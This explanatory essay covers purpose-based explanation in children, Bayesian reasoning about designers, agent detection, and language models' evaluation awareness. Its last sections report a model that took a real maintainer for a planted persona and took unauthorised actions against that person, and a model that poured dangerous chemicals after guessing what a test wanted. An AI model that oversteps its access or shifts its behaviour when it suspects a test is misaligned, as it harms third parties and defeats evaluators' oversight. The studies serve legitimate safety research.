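If people explain things by purpose by default, children should learn explanations based on purpose more easily than others. Lombrozo, Bonawitz and Scalise tested this with 60 children, mostly aged four and five, and a picture book about an invented planet called Bizorm. One group heard purposes for five things on Bizorm, such as that its caves are dark so that animals can hide in them. Another group heard mechanisms, such as that the caves are dark because they have no holes for light to shine through. For the third group, the experimenter just said, "Wow, look at this!"

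The children then explained, in their own words, new pictures of the same five kinds of thing. After that, they did the same for five things on Earth that the book had not covered: a hot desert, a narrow river, loud thunder, a deep canyon and a steaming volcano. The table shows the average number of explanations of each kind, out of five.

| | Same kinds of thing: purposes | Same kinds of thing: mechanisms | New kinds of thing: purposes | New kinds of thing: mechanisms |
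|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children who had heard purposes | 3.20 | 0.20 | 1.05 | 2.00 |
| Children who had heard mechanisms | 0.15 | 3.00 | 0.45 | 3.40 |
| Children who had heard neither | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 2.40 |

Children learned both kinds of explanation about equally well. When they explained new things, hearing mechanisms reliably increased the number of mechanisms they gave, by one. Hearing purposes increased the number of purposes by 0.7, which was not a reliable increase, but the two gains did not differ significantly. Lombrozo and colleagues warn against reading too much into the lack of a difference, because a bias too weak to detect in 60 children could still grow over years of learning or over generations.

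The bottom row matters more than the comparison between the trained groups. Children who had heard no explanations gave a purpose for an average of only 0.35 of the five things on Earth (7%), and a mechanism nearly half the time. Many of the mechanisms were poor ("because it's electricity"), but they were the right sort of answer. These children were about as old as the ones who told King Puppet what mountains and clouds were for. Preschoolers will readily give a purpose when asked for one, but they don't seem to think of one first when asked why thunder is loud.

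The choice of items may have contributed to the findings. Thunder and volcanoes do something visible or audible, and the London children preferred physical causes for storms and floods, though they often gave purposes when asked why the first monkey or river existed. Asking why something exists at all probably invites a purpose in a way that asking about one of its features doesn't.

It is tempting to conclude that a few good examples could cure children of purposes, and that Kelemen's lesson on clouds failed because it gave only one. Lombrozo and colleagues suggest something like this. In Kelemen's experiment without the pictured animals, a more explicit lesson went no better. Half the children heard which of two answers a scientist would choose about fluffy clouds, and they went on to choose purposes more often than the others, 77% of the time compared with 63%, counting the questions about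 animals as well. But the two kinds of training are hard to compare. Kelemen's children picked between two answers, whereas the Bizorm training worked on answers that children gave in their own words. When the Bizorm children also picked between two answers, they chose purposes about half the time and the training made no reliable difference. (They had just given an answer of their own, and a second question can make children think that their first answer was wrong.)

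### Learning too much from coincidence

Some people may overattribute purpose because of a fault in how they learn what causes what. Ongchoco, Castiello and Corlett (2023), in *Excessive teleological thinking is driven by aberrant associations*, studied this using blocking, an effect Leon Kamin reported in 1969. Kamin's rats learned that a tone predicts an electric shock. He then played the tone together with a light, again followed by a shock. The rats learned little about the light because the tone already led them to expect the shock.

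Ongchoco and colleagues asked people to imagine being an allergist and to predict a patient's reactions to food. Suppose the patient eats peaches and gets a rash every time. Later the patient eats peaches and rice together and gets the same rash. Most people will go on blaming the peaches. A simple rule captures why:

change in blame = learning rate × (what happened − what the person expected)

In this invented example, a rash counts as 1, no rash counts as 0, and the learning rate is one half. The expectation of a rash rises from 0 to 0.5 after one meal of peaches, to 0.75 after two, and to about 0.98 after six. When rice is then added to the meal, the rash differs from what the person expected by only 0.02, so the rice gets about 0.01 of blame. For somebody who stays surprised by rashes they should expect, the difference might still be 0.4. The rice would then get 0.2 of blame from one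 meal, and that person would have learned to see it as a cause when it only coincided with the rash.

People can also reach the right answer by reasoning. In a second version of the task, they first learned that when two foods each cause a reaction, eating them together causes a stronger one. So if peaches and rice together produce only the usual rash, the rice must be harmless. Comparing the two versions gives some evidence of whether seeing too many purposes goes with faulty associations or faulty reasoning.

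The researchers used a questionnaire about pairs of life events to measure how much purpose people saw in them. In one pair, a power cut forces you to do a big job by hand, and then you get a raise. Participants rated how far the power cut had happened for a purpose. Across three experiments with 200 people each, those who saw more purpose in such events were more likely to blame the rice in the version without the rule about stronger reactions. Everyone in the last two experiments did both versions. In the combined data from those two, performance on the version without the rule predicted purpose ratings (β = 0.28, p = .003), but performance on the reasoning version did not reliably predict them (β = 0.13, p = .16).

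The difference between those coefficients is less impressive than the paper's title suggests. In the second experiment alone they were close, at 0.28 and 0.21, and most of the difference came from the third. A further analysis found a significant difference between the versions. Because the coefficients are correlations, they can't establish that faulty associations lead people to accept purposes. Still, they offer another possible explanation of why people who reflect less accept more purposes. Such people may be learning connections that aren't there, rather than failing to suppress a belief about design.

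Ongchoco and colleagues note that they tested only the purposes people attribute to events, so it is not yet known whether the same fault leads anyone to think that rocks are for scratching. They also suggest that people who infer a cause tend to infer an agent, which would lead them from seeing a coincidence to believing that somebody arranged it. The questionnaire had no question about who had arranged the power cut, so this remains a guess. At most, the experiments support an account of how some people come to make the purpose claim about events in their lives. They neither strengthen nor weaken the design claim.

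### Do purposes commit anyone to a designer?

How to interpret the findings depends on what people mean when they explain something by its purpose. Lombrozo and Carey (2006), in *Functional explanation and the function of explanation*, began with an analysis by the philosopher Larry Wright. On his view, a thing is there for some function if it has that effect and is there because it has that effect. Both design and natural selection can meet these conditions. Eyes enable animals to see, and animals have eyes because eyes enabled their ancestors to see. Animals may scratch themselves on a pointy rock, but the rock isn't pointy for that reason, so scratching is not its function.

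To test whether people think this way, Lombrozo and Carey gave 36 Harvard undergraduates short stories. In one, Sally owns a park where tourists picnic in caves and like the large ones because they echo. Sally knows this and enlarges all the caves to produce the echo. In another version, she notices only that large caves are popular, and enlarges the rest without knowing why tourists like them. In a third, she enlarges them by accident while making them safer. The students judged whether "because larger caves produce audible echoes" was an acceptable answer to why the caves are large.

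Across this and similar stories, 86% accepted the purpose when someone had intended it and 17% when it was an accident. When the echo had helped cause the change but nobody had intended an echo, 50% accepted it. Acceptance did not differ reliably between stories about a cave, a cat's ears and a satellite dish. In later experiments, acceptance also depended on whether the process followed a general, predictable pattern. So adults mostly want the function to have helped bring the thing about, and many don't require anyone to have intended it.

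This seems to conflict with the finding that people endorse purposes that explicitly aren't causes. But the example of the straws that became wind chimes suggests that both can be true, because people apply the stricter standard when they want to know why a thing is the way it is and a looser one when they want to know what it is for.

Whether a child's explanation implies a designer depends on which standard the child uses. A seven-year-old who applies the strict one to the rock must think that the animals' itch somehow helped to make it pointy, and the most obvious way for that to happen is that somebody planned it. A child who applies the looser standard need not believe in a designer. Lombrozo and Carey tested only adults, but the London interviews mildly favour the looser standard, because if children used the strict one, their answers about purposes and designers should have correlated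 much more strongly than about .3.

None of the four alternatives fully explains away the overattribution of purpose, but the findings support a weaker claim than "children see everything as existing for a purpose". The effect is clearest among children in the early school years when an adult suggests a purpose or asks why a thing exists at all, and it is faint when preschoolers have to say why a river is narrow. Children seem ready to accept a purpose when one is offered and they can't think of a better explanation, rather than presuming that everything has one.

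The evidence that people infer designers is much weaker. Wording, relations and associations can't explain why anyone says yes when asked whether something was made, but testimony can explain many of the children's answers, and no study here rules it out. Testimony is a weaker explanation for the nonbelievers who answered under time pressure, although they too live among people who talk about a creator. Testing first graders in mainland China would help evaluate this explanation, because they share the preference for purposes but presumably hear much less about God. If they also said that somebody made the mountains, testimony would be a less likely explanation.

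## When a learner should conclude that there is a designer

Unlike a psychologist scoring a child's answer about a rock, a learner trying to work out whether its own surroundings have a designer has no answer key. It has only the evidence, and probability theory gives a rule for how far that evidence should change its mind:

posterior odds of design = prior odds of design × likelihood ratio

A learner starts with prior odds that there is a designer and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio of an observation to get the posterior odds. The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the observation is if there is a designer than if there isn't. A ratio above 1 favours design, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. This is Bayes' rule for two rival hypotheses, and it also underlies inverse planning.

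### Why an improbable event isn't enough

People often argue for a designer by looking at only half of the ratio. They say that something would be very unlikely to happen by chance and conclude that somebody must have arranged it. *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning*, by the philosopher Sober, uses an example from the statistician Richard Royall to explain why this doesn't follow. A servant brings you one of two urns. In the first, 2% of the balls are white, and in the second, 0.0001% are. You draw a white ball. This was unlikely even from the first urn, but it favours that urn by 20,000 to 1 because it was so much less likely from the second.

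The same reasoning explains when an event should make us suspicious. *Detecting Design* (Wood, 2009) discusses an example from the philosopher John Leslie, in which Smith deals the cards and wins a million dollars with a hand of thirteen spades. The chance of that hand in a fair deal is about one in 635 billion, but any other particular hand of thirteen cards is equally unlikely.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one dealer in 10,000 cheats and that a cheat would choose exactly this hand one time in a hundred. The likelihood ratio is then about 6 billion, and the odds that Smith cheated are about 635,000 to 1. If Smith had dealt himself a worthless mixture of suits, the odds would hardly have risen, because a cheat is no more likely than an honest dealer to produce that hand. The calculation therefore depends on knowing which hands a cheat would want.

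### Judgments that don't discriminate

The rule applies to people's judgments as well as to events. When a child says that a thing exists for a purpose, that answer is weaker evidence of purpose the more often the child would say the same about things that have none.

Suppose you learn only that a participant in Kelemen's 1999 experiment with animals and rocks chose a self-serving purpose over a physical answer. You have to guess whether the question was about an animal's body part or something nonliving, and before learning this you considered the two equally likely.

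Second graders chose the purpose on 72% of trials for both body parts and nonliving things. The likelihood ratio is 1, so if you initially thought a question was equally likely to be about either, a second grader's choice of the purpose shouldn't change that. Undergraduates chose the purpose on 81% of trials for body parts and 13% for nonliving things. That ratio is about 6.2, so an undergraduate's choice of the purpose raises the probability that the question was about a body part from 50% to about 86%. A choice of the physical answer would lower it from 50% to about 18%.

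The second graders were often right about the animals, because a long neck does have a function. But they accepted functions for ponds just as often, so their correct answers are not evidence that they had noticed anything special about necks. Their answers about social purposes would have been slightly misleading, because they chose these purposes on 59% of trials for body parts and 78% for nonliving things. If both kinds of trial were equally likely, hearing that a second grader had chosen a social purpose should lower your estimate that the trial was about a body part from 50% to about 43%.

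This only illustrates the rule. The task measured which explanations people preferred, and a biological function is not a design, so the figures don't show how well people can tell designed things from undesigned ones. The undergraduates' 13% is also only four answers out of 32, so a few different choices would have changed their ratio a lot.

The probability that a thing has a function also depends on how common functions are. If only one thing in a hundred had a function, an undergraduate's judgment that a thing had one would raise the probability from 1% to about 6%, so most of the things undergraduates credited with a function would have none.

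If a program would conclude that somebody set its tasks no matter what they were, it is in the same position as the second graders. Its conclusion may be true, but it isn't evidence that somebody set the tasks.

### What the idea of a designer costs

The odds rule takes the prior odds as given. One way to set them, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s, is to measure the length of each hypothesis's description in bits (binary digits), using some fixed programming language. Each extra bit halves the hypothesis's prior probability. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) describes a version of this scheme for deciding whether something is an agent.

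Evidence can be measured in bits as well. If a hypothesis makes an observation twice as probable as its rival does, it gains one bit. A longer hypothesis therefore overtakes a shorter one when it has gained as many bits from the evidence as it cost to describe:

number of tasks needed = extra bits to describe the designer ÷ bits saved per task

In an example with invented numbers, a learner is solving a series of puzzles. The hypothesis that someone designed them takes 20 more bits to describe than the hypothesis that no one did, so the prior odds of a designer are about one in a million. Each puzzle is about 1.4 times as probable if someone designed it, which offsets half a bit of that difference. After 40 puzzles, the two hypotheses are equally probable.

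A second learner sees the same puzzles but already has a concept of agents, because it has had to predict animals or people before. It only needs to suppose that one more agent exists and sets puzzles, rather than build the idea of something with goals from nothing. If that supposition takes 5 bits to specify, a designer becomes as likely as not after 10 puzzles. After 20 puzzles, the second learner should be about 97% confident in a designer, while the first should give it a probability of about one in a thousand.

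Neither learner has made a mistake, and each puzzle was equally strong evidence for both. A learner may assume a designer readily or conclude that there is one only after much evidence, depending on what it already knows and how much the idea improves its predictions. Human children are much more like the second learner, because they have been explaining movements by goals since infancy.

The number of bits that a designer hypothesis saves per task may matter even more than the number needed to state it, and the saving depends on the best explanation available without a designer. Suppose the first learner adopts the rule that every puzzle has a solution and is slightly harder than the last, which takes few bits to state. If this rule predicts the puzzles as well as the designer hypothesis would, adding a designer saves nothing, and the learner should never conclude that there is one, however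 many puzzles it solves.

A learner has reason to suppose there is a designer when that lets it predict something the plain rule misses. For example, a teacher might go back to easier puzzles after the learner fails several in a row, or introduce each new kind of puzzle with a simple one. The learner could add a separate rule for each habit, but with enough habits, a description of one teacher would be shorter than the list of rules.

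Describing a designer adds a fixed length to a hypothesis, so a long enough run of evidence can always outweigh that penalty if the designer hypothesis predicts better. Orseau and colleagues make the same point about their own scheme, in which the influence of the prior soon disappears as observations accumulate. But the choice of programming language can make a large difference over a short run, and no language is neutral. For example, a language with a built-in term for "agent" shortens the descriptions of agents, which makes hypotheses about them more probable from the start.

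### When false alarms are worth having

The rules so far concern what a learner should believe, but how it should act also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Wood quotes the anthropologist Stewart Guthrie, who wrote in 1980 that "one real enemy justifies a hundred false alarms". Mistaking a bear for a bush can be fatal, while mistaking a bush for a bear only wastes a little energy running away.

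This argument gives a threshold for action. Someone should react as if an agent were present whenever

probability of an agent > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss does a hundred times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is a probability of 1/101, or just under 1%. An animal that runs when the probability of danger is barely above the threshold will run from nothing about 99 times in 100, but it will still do better than one that waits to be sure.

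The threshold also determines how much evidence is needed. If one rustle in a thousand comes from a predator, running makes sense only if the sound is at least about ten times as probable with a predator there as without one. For a predator to be more likely than not, the sound would have to be about a thousand times as probable with one there.

Those two figures are easy to confuse. The argument justifies running from a rustle that is probably the wind, but it doesn't make the rustle any less likely to be the wind. Wood suggests that in such cases it may be reasonable, at least initially, to hold the false belief, because a mind with little time needs quick rules that work well in its environment. Minds may have evolved to work this way. But a creature able to keep its estimate separate from its decision could be just as cautious without holding the false belief.

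Guthrie used the argument to explain religion. In his view, people see the world as humanlike because doing so is a good bet even when it turns out wrong. The psychologist Justin Barrett extended the idea from humans to agents in general and in 2000 named it the hyperactive agent detection device. He proposed that people detect agents from slight cues, such as a noise or a moving shadow, and that the many false alarms help create and sustain belief in unseen beings.

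The hypothesis became very popular, but Van Leeuwen and van Elk found little support for it when they reviewed the evidence in *Seeking the supernatural*. They accept that people easily perceive agents who aren't there. In some experiments, participants reported faces in 30% to 40% of images that contained only random noise. But Van Leeuwen and van Elk found no single device responsible. Several brain areas respond to faces, bodies, voices and lifelike movement, and the area best known for responding to faces also responds to cars in car experts and to birds in bird experts.

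They found even less evidence that false alarms lead to belief. In a 2014 experiment by Bastiaan Rutjens, people answered questions about their religiousness while looking at either a pair of eyes or a geometric figure. The eyes were supposed to make people feel that someone was there, but those who saw them tended to report being slightly less religious. Four studies by Jonathan Jong also found no effect of agent-like pictures on belief.

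In six studies, van Elk and others tested the reverse by presenting words such as "God", "angel" and "devil" and then asking people to pick out human figures or faces in noisy displays. The words did not produce more false alarms. Van Leeuwen and van Elk acknowledge that experiments of this kind are often unreliable, so these results don't refute the hypothesis.

People who believe in the paranormal see more faces and intentions in random patterns, but believing may make people look for agents, or some third trait may cause both. Having religious parents who visibly act on their faith predicts religious belief much better than this tendency does. Van Leeuwen and van Elk therefore propose, contrary to the usual account, that people first learn from their culture that gods or spirits exist, and then seek out places and rituals in which they might feel the presence of one.

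Later assessments range from cautious to dismissive. Szymanek (2024) describes the experimental results as inconclusive and points to Andersen's (2019) newer approach. This approach draws on predictive processing, the theory that the brain perceives by comparing its expectations with sensory input. In terms of the odds rule, people would then differ mainly in their prior odds. For example, a person who expects ghosts in a dark wood needs only a faint noise to perceive one.

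Willard and Russell-Wilks (2025), in *Belief as explanation*, go much further and say that nearly thirty years of research has produced no supportive evidence. They even dispute that people's detection of agents is hyperactive, citing a 2019 study in which people facing ambiguous cues leaned towards seeing no agent. People do see faces in clouds and cars, but they correct the error within about a quarter of a second.

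Willard and Russell-Wilks also reinterpret a famous experiment that is often used as an example of overdetection. In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people an animation of moving shapes, and the viewers described jealousy and anger. Heider and Simmel had deliberately made the shapes move like people, so on this interpretation the viewers made a correct designer inference by picking up what the film was meant to show.

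Willard and Russell-Wilks suggest that people come to believe in unseen agents through slow, effortful reasoning rather than a detection device. On their account, people turn to minds as explanations when something matters to them and they can't find a simpler cause, as with a drought or an undeserved misfortune. If they are right, such belief should decline where science offers better explanations.

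Their verdict on the older hypothesis is probably a little too harsh, and they have a rival theory to promote. In a 2024 defence, Atkinson argues that critics have confused explaining how religion began with explaining how it persists. The claim about brief false alarms also fits the finding that infants treated a mechanical claw as an agent only after it had blocked somebody's goal. But the evidence is weakest for the next step, from a momentary impression to a lasting belief.

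The error-cost argument would not explain why people infer a designer in any case, because it applies to agents who are nearby and may be about to act. Failing to infer that someone made a mountain does not put anyone in physical danger, so there is no obvious reason for evolution to have lowered the threshold for that conclusion.

### An algorithm that weighs agents against devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg, who worked at DeepMind and the University of Sussex, developed an algorithm to calculate whether a system is an agent. It takes a record of the system's inputs and outputs and compares two descriptions of the system, either as a device that responds to its inputs according to fixed rules or as an agent that acts to achieve some goal.

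Mechanical and purposive descriptions can suit the same object to different degrees. A falling stone is easier to predict from Newton's laws than from a wish to reach the ground, since the wish would not explain the curve of its path. A thermostat is about equally easy to describe either way. The go program AlphaGo contains a network that picks moves without looking ahead. Yet describing that network mechanically would take a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts its moves fairly well.

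Orseau and colleagues tested the idea on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The calculation has three steps:

1. Under the device description, the triangle's next move depends only on its last move and on what is in the square ahead. There are 24 such situations, and the algorithm considers every way of responding to them, allowing for occasional deviations.
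2. Under the agent description, the triangle is heading for one of the four balloons. The algorithm works out the best moves towards each one and allows for some mistakes, averaging over the balloons and over different rates of error.
3. Each description now gives a probability for the whole path. The algorithm starts with even odds and applies Bayes' rule, so the ratio of the two probabilities gives the final odds.

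The table shows the odds that follow from the published results.

| What the triangle did | Better description | Odds in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 250 million to 1 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | Device | Over 30 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
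| Headed for one balloon, then went to another | Agent | About 700 trillion to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

(For the triangle that turned at walls, the likelihoods in the paper imply even higher odds than the probability it reports. The table uses the lower figure.)

The inefficient journey gave stronger evidence of a goal than the direct one. One-year-olds in the jumping-circle experiment did not expect efficient action after seeing needless detours, but the algorithm allows for mistakes, and a longer path gives it more moves to evaluate. That balloon was also hard to reach, so even a clumsy route to it was difficult to explain as a set of simple reactions.

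The fifth path shows how much the conclusion depends on which hypotheses the observer considers. The algorithm favoured an agent because Orseau and colleagues had allowed agents to change their goals. Without that option, it would have favoured a device for the same path by about a trillion to 1.

An observer's built-in knowledge can also bias the result towards finding an agent. Orseau and colleagues considered a version of the prior that penalises explanations for the computing time they need. It doesn't count the computation used for planning against the agent description, but it does count it against the description of a device that behaves the same way. They warn that everything might then look like an agent, and suggest compensating by counting the length of each goal twice. A person who has spent a lifetime predicting other people also has planning machinery ready, which is one way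 to understand how a sensible method could find too many agents.

However, the algorithm tests only the goal claim, and Orseau and colleagues say they leave out the design stance. The experimenter could make the triangle follow any path, including the circles, so even a triangle that the algorithm correctly classed as a device could be following somebody's plan. To detect the planner, the algorithm would need to compare planned paths with unplanned ones, which would require assumptions about what a planner might want.

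### Knowing that there is a designer and knowing what they want

The hypothesis that someone designed something predicts very little by itself. Sober illustrates this with the vertebrate eye, which advocates of intelligent design attribute to a designer because they think evolution was unlikely to produce it. To compare the two hypotheses, we need to know how probable the eye's features are if somebody designed it. A designer might have wanted exactly those features or disliked them. Unless we know something about the designer's goals and abilities, we can't estimate that probability, so we can't calculate the likelihood ratio.

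We can tell that mousetraps and the faces on Mount Rushmore were designed because we know a great deal about human beings and the sorts of things they make. To estimate how likely an unknown designer would be to make an eye, we would have to average over every possible designer, including those who would never make one, and Sober sees no way of doing that even approximately.

Supposing a designer who wanted precisely the features we observe doesn't help. As Sober notes, a defender of evolution could likewise suppose that natural selection produced precisely those features. The problem is that a list of everything the designer wanted is about as long as a list of the features themselves, so the hypothesis takes as many bits to state as it saves. Sober would accept assumptions about a designer only if there is independent evidence for them.

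*Where the Design Argument Goes Wrong* (2022) objects that this remedy is too strict because it would rule out clearly valid everyday reasoning. An archaeologist, for instance, can tell that somebody carved a stone without knowing what it was for. Sober could reply that the archaeologist knows a lot about people who carve stones. But the objection seems right in that a learner may start with guesses about a designer's aims and test them along with the designer's existence, much as Orseau and colleagues' algorithm averages over four balloons. The guesses must be few or simple enough to justify the bits needed to describe them, and they must lead to different predictions.

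Even then, a learner can become nearly certain that there is a designer while learning nothing about what the designer wants. Suppose that a puzzle-solving program thinks it equally likely that somebody sets its puzzles and that nobody does. If there is a setter, it is equally likely to be a trainer who wants the program to improve or a customer who just needs the answers. Both would set only puzzles that have solutions, whereas half of the puzzles that arise without a setter have one. (These numbers are invented too.)

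After ten puzzles that all have solutions, the odds that someone set them are 1,024 to 1, a probability of about 99.9%. But a trainer and a customer were equally likely to set solvable puzzles, so each still has a probability of just under 50%. If the program had not considered customers, it would be 99.9% sure that a trainer set the puzzles. If a customer had set them, the program would correctly infer that someone did but be wrong about why.

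Additional solvable puzzles would not correct it. The program would need to consider the other possibility and then observe something that the two setters would do differently. A trainer might respond to a mistake with a similar puzzle four times out of five, and a customer only one time in five. Three mistakes, each followed by a similar puzzle, would favour the trainer by 64 to 1. A language model that mistakes a real request for a test has made this second kind of error, because it is right that someone set the task but wrong about what they wanted.

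## What language models infer about who set their tasks

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can comment on who might have set their tasks. In the middle of a job, a model may write that the job looks like a test. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, or its stated belief, that someone is testing it. It is the closest measured case to a machine inferring a designer, because calling something a test means concluding that somebody arranged the situation to learn something from it.

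In this setting, a hit is a test that the model calls a test, and a false alarm is an ordinary request that it calls a test. We need both rates to judge how well a model distinguishes tests from ordinary requests.

A model that mistakes a real request for a test is wrong only about what somebody wanted. Simulation awareness, the recognition or stated belief that the surroundings are simulated, can lead to a more basic error. A model that takes a real stranger for a character in a simulation is wrong to think that anybody put the stranger there. It infers design where there is none, which is much closer to the child's mistake about the rock.

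### Recognising a test

A model can distinguish tests from ordinary requests without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for this distinction in the internal activity of six models whose weights are public. They gave each model 16 pairs of prompts, telling it in one prompt of each pair that it was talking to a real user and in the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They took the average difference in activity between the two as a direction and used it as a probe, scoring new prompts by how far their activity lay along that direction.

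They then scored prompts that didn't mention who was talking. Some were real conversations from a public collection, and others were questions from a benchmark that tests whether models are honest. In every model, the probe at the best layer separated the two with an AUROC above 0.7, which means it would correctly rank a randomly chosen pair, one prompt of each kind, more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

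This ability is real but modest, and at some layers the probe did worse than guessing. Benchmark questions also look different from chat, so the probe may partly be detecting format. But format is a good clue that somebody is setting a test, and people use it too.

Public versions of the Olmo models from several stages of training allow a further comparison. The distinction was already present in the base model, which had only learned to predict text. It became clearer after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and stayed about the same through two later stages. The models probably picked up the distinction from text, since they had it before they were tested as finished assistants.

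Another model, acting as judge, found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers to the honesty questions. The probe's rating of how test-like a prompt was correlated only weakly (below .19) with whether the model commented on testing. Yet when Heidari and colleagues artificially pushed a model's activity towards the evaluator side, comments about testing became more common. The absence of such comments is therefore poor evidence that a model has not detected a test.

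Models identify tasks as tests much more often when asked outright than they do unprompted in their reasoning. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, gave fresh copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 records of the same model's work and asked whether each record came from an evaluation or from real use. They also checked how often GPT-5.2's reasoning during the work stated that someone was testing its alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend).

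| | Tests | Real ChatGPT conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh copy, when asked, calls it an evaluation | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% |
| The model's own reasoning mentions an alignment test, unasked | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |

The fresh copies relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file called "solution". They missed almost no tests, but that doesn't make their labels reliable, because they also mislabelled a small share of real conversations as tests. If one conversation in 1,000 were a test, a figure invented for illustration, about 98 of every 100 conversations they labelled as tests would be real, because there are so many more real conversations to mislabel.

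An unprompted remark would be better evidence. If one conversation in 1,000 were an alignment test, such a remark would raise the probability that a conversation was a test from 0.1% to between 6% and 60%, depending on the kind of test.

### Mistaking ordinary requests for tests

Williams and colleagues had the impression, which they call anecdotal, that the 5.38% of false alarms came largely from users informally testing what the model could do or asking for help with school assignments. Both count as mistakes because neither is a developer's evaluation, but they are understandable. A user who sets the model a riddle to see whether it can cope is testing the model, and a teacher who sets homework is testing a pupil. Unlike the pointy rock, these questions have an author who wanted to test someone.

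Models also accept the idea of a test much more often than they volunteer it. In real conversations, the rate was about 300 times as high when the researchers asked. The two measures differ in other ways, since one covers tests of every kind and comes from a second copy of the model reading the record afterwards. Still, the gap resembles one in Evans's study, where the youngest children accepted a creator more readily than they suggested one.

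False alarms appear to be far more common in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026). Baek, Li and colleagues had GPT-5 write pairs of paragraphs, one in the style of an AI researcher and one in the style of an ordinary user, and attached them to programming questions. They then asked several models whether the interaction was an evaluation. Even when the system prompt (the instructions a developer places before a conversation) stated that the model was deployed and serving a real user, the probability that a model called the interaction an evaluation was between 15% and 55%. The probabilities were similar or higher with an empty system prompt, and the researcher style raised them by 13 to 27 percentage points compared with the ordinary style.

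Baek and colleagues conclude that models may have an "innate" awareness of evaluation that does not depend on the system prompt. But these prompts were part of an experiment, so a model that answered "evaluation" despite being told it had a real user was right. The rates of 15% to 55% are therefore hit rates, and they measure how often each model disregarded a false assurance. Such answers would count as false alarms only if models also gave them to people who really were using them for work, which this experiment could not test.

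One result suggests that models do not conclude by default, with little thought, that a prompt is an evaluation. If they did, a model that thinks for longer should be more likely to give up that conclusion, as Kelemen's account predicts for adults. But versions of three models that reason at length before answering classified more prompts as evaluations than versions that answer straight away, by 9.3 percentage points for one model and 30.8 for another. The reasoning versions picked out details such as a suspiciously textbook-like completeness, which the quicker versions explained away. The versions differ in training as well as in time to think, so the comparison is not strictly equivalent to hurrying people.

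A fairer way to count false alarms is to keep the task the same and vary only whether the session is real. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, did this with its own staff's sessions on Claude Code, a coding assistant (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). It summarised the tasks and ran them again in a simulation, with another AI model playing the user and producing the computer's responses. It then gave three Claude models a real session and a simulated one and asked which was more likely to be an evaluation.

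Most of the models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. When asked about one session at a time, they labeled real and simulated sessions as evaluations at similar rates. For everyday coding, then, the label "evaluation" gave almost no information about whether anyone had staged the session. The second graders' answers were similarly uninformative about whether something had a purpose, since they chose purposes as often for ponds as for necks.

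The same models did recognise the Institute's sabotage scenarios as tests. In these scenarios, a model working as a research assistant has a chance to undermine safety research, and the models' reasoning often mentioned the sensitivity and high stakes of the situation. Souly and colleagues point out that a real job of that kind would raise the same suspicion, and that models are probably not yet doing such jobs. Researchers therefore have little real high-stakes work with which to measure how often models mistake it for a test, and the models may have spotted these tests only because they treat every dramatic situation as one.

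Experiments with simulated robots help test whether models see staging everywhere. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six models in scenes with a hidden hazard, where they controlled a robot arm or answered questions about a robot. Where the models' reasoning was visible, it suggested that they suspected a test in 19% of single-answer episodes and 6% of episodes in which they acted step by step. Most of the episodes with signs of suspicion came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The models rarely remarked that the scenes were simulated, although the camera images were plainly not photographs.

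Whether a model suspected a test also depended on what it had just seen. Models often suspected one when early versions of the benchmark presented a hazard immediately, so Alt put one or two dull tasks first.

A model can correctly identify a test without having a stable view of what the tester wants. In one episode, DeepSeek identified the scene in its reasoning as a simulated evaluation and guessed that the right response might be to refuse to mix two dangerous chemicals. A little later it guessed that "the eval probably wants the pour done", and it poured the chemicals.

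### The developer who was taken for a character

In July 2026, the Institute was testing Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 in a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to find text hidden on a practice network. The Institute had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Mythos 5 came across a real software maintainer who had nothing to do with the exercise, described this person as a persona the organisers had planted, and took unauthorised actions against the maintainer.

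In the Institute's investigation, published in November as *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took Mythos 5's summary of its own progress, replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, and asked several models whether the maintainer was real. From the answers, they compiled 15 types of justification that they considered clearly invalid. All 15 were for the maintainer being simulated, and they saw no clearly invalid argument that the maintainer was real.

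The table gives some of the types, with the share of answers that contained each.

| What the model cited as a sign of staging | Share of answers | Why it isn't one |
|---|---|---|
| The project contains a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant | 90% | Human programmers who use such assistants keep the same file |
| The maintainer invites feedback or contributions | 49% | Many real developers do |
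| The exercise must have a reliable solution | 34% | This assumes that the maintainer is part of the solution |
| The project fits the theme of the exercise | 21% | The model had found it by searching for that theme |
| The date is 2026 | 12% | It was 2026 |
| Independent sources agree about the dates | 1% | Consistency counts against a simulation |

The first two clues have likelihood ratios of about 1, because a real maintainer would be as likely to produce them as an invented one. The match with the theme is also weak evidence, because the model searched for projects on that theme and would have found matching ones whether or not somebody had planted them.

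The argument from solvability most resembles the children's answers. The argument is that the exercise needed a way in and this person would have supplied one, so the designers must have put the person there for that purpose. Like the children's explanation of the pointy rock, it relies on a thing's usefulness to somebody instead of evidence about how the thing came to be there.

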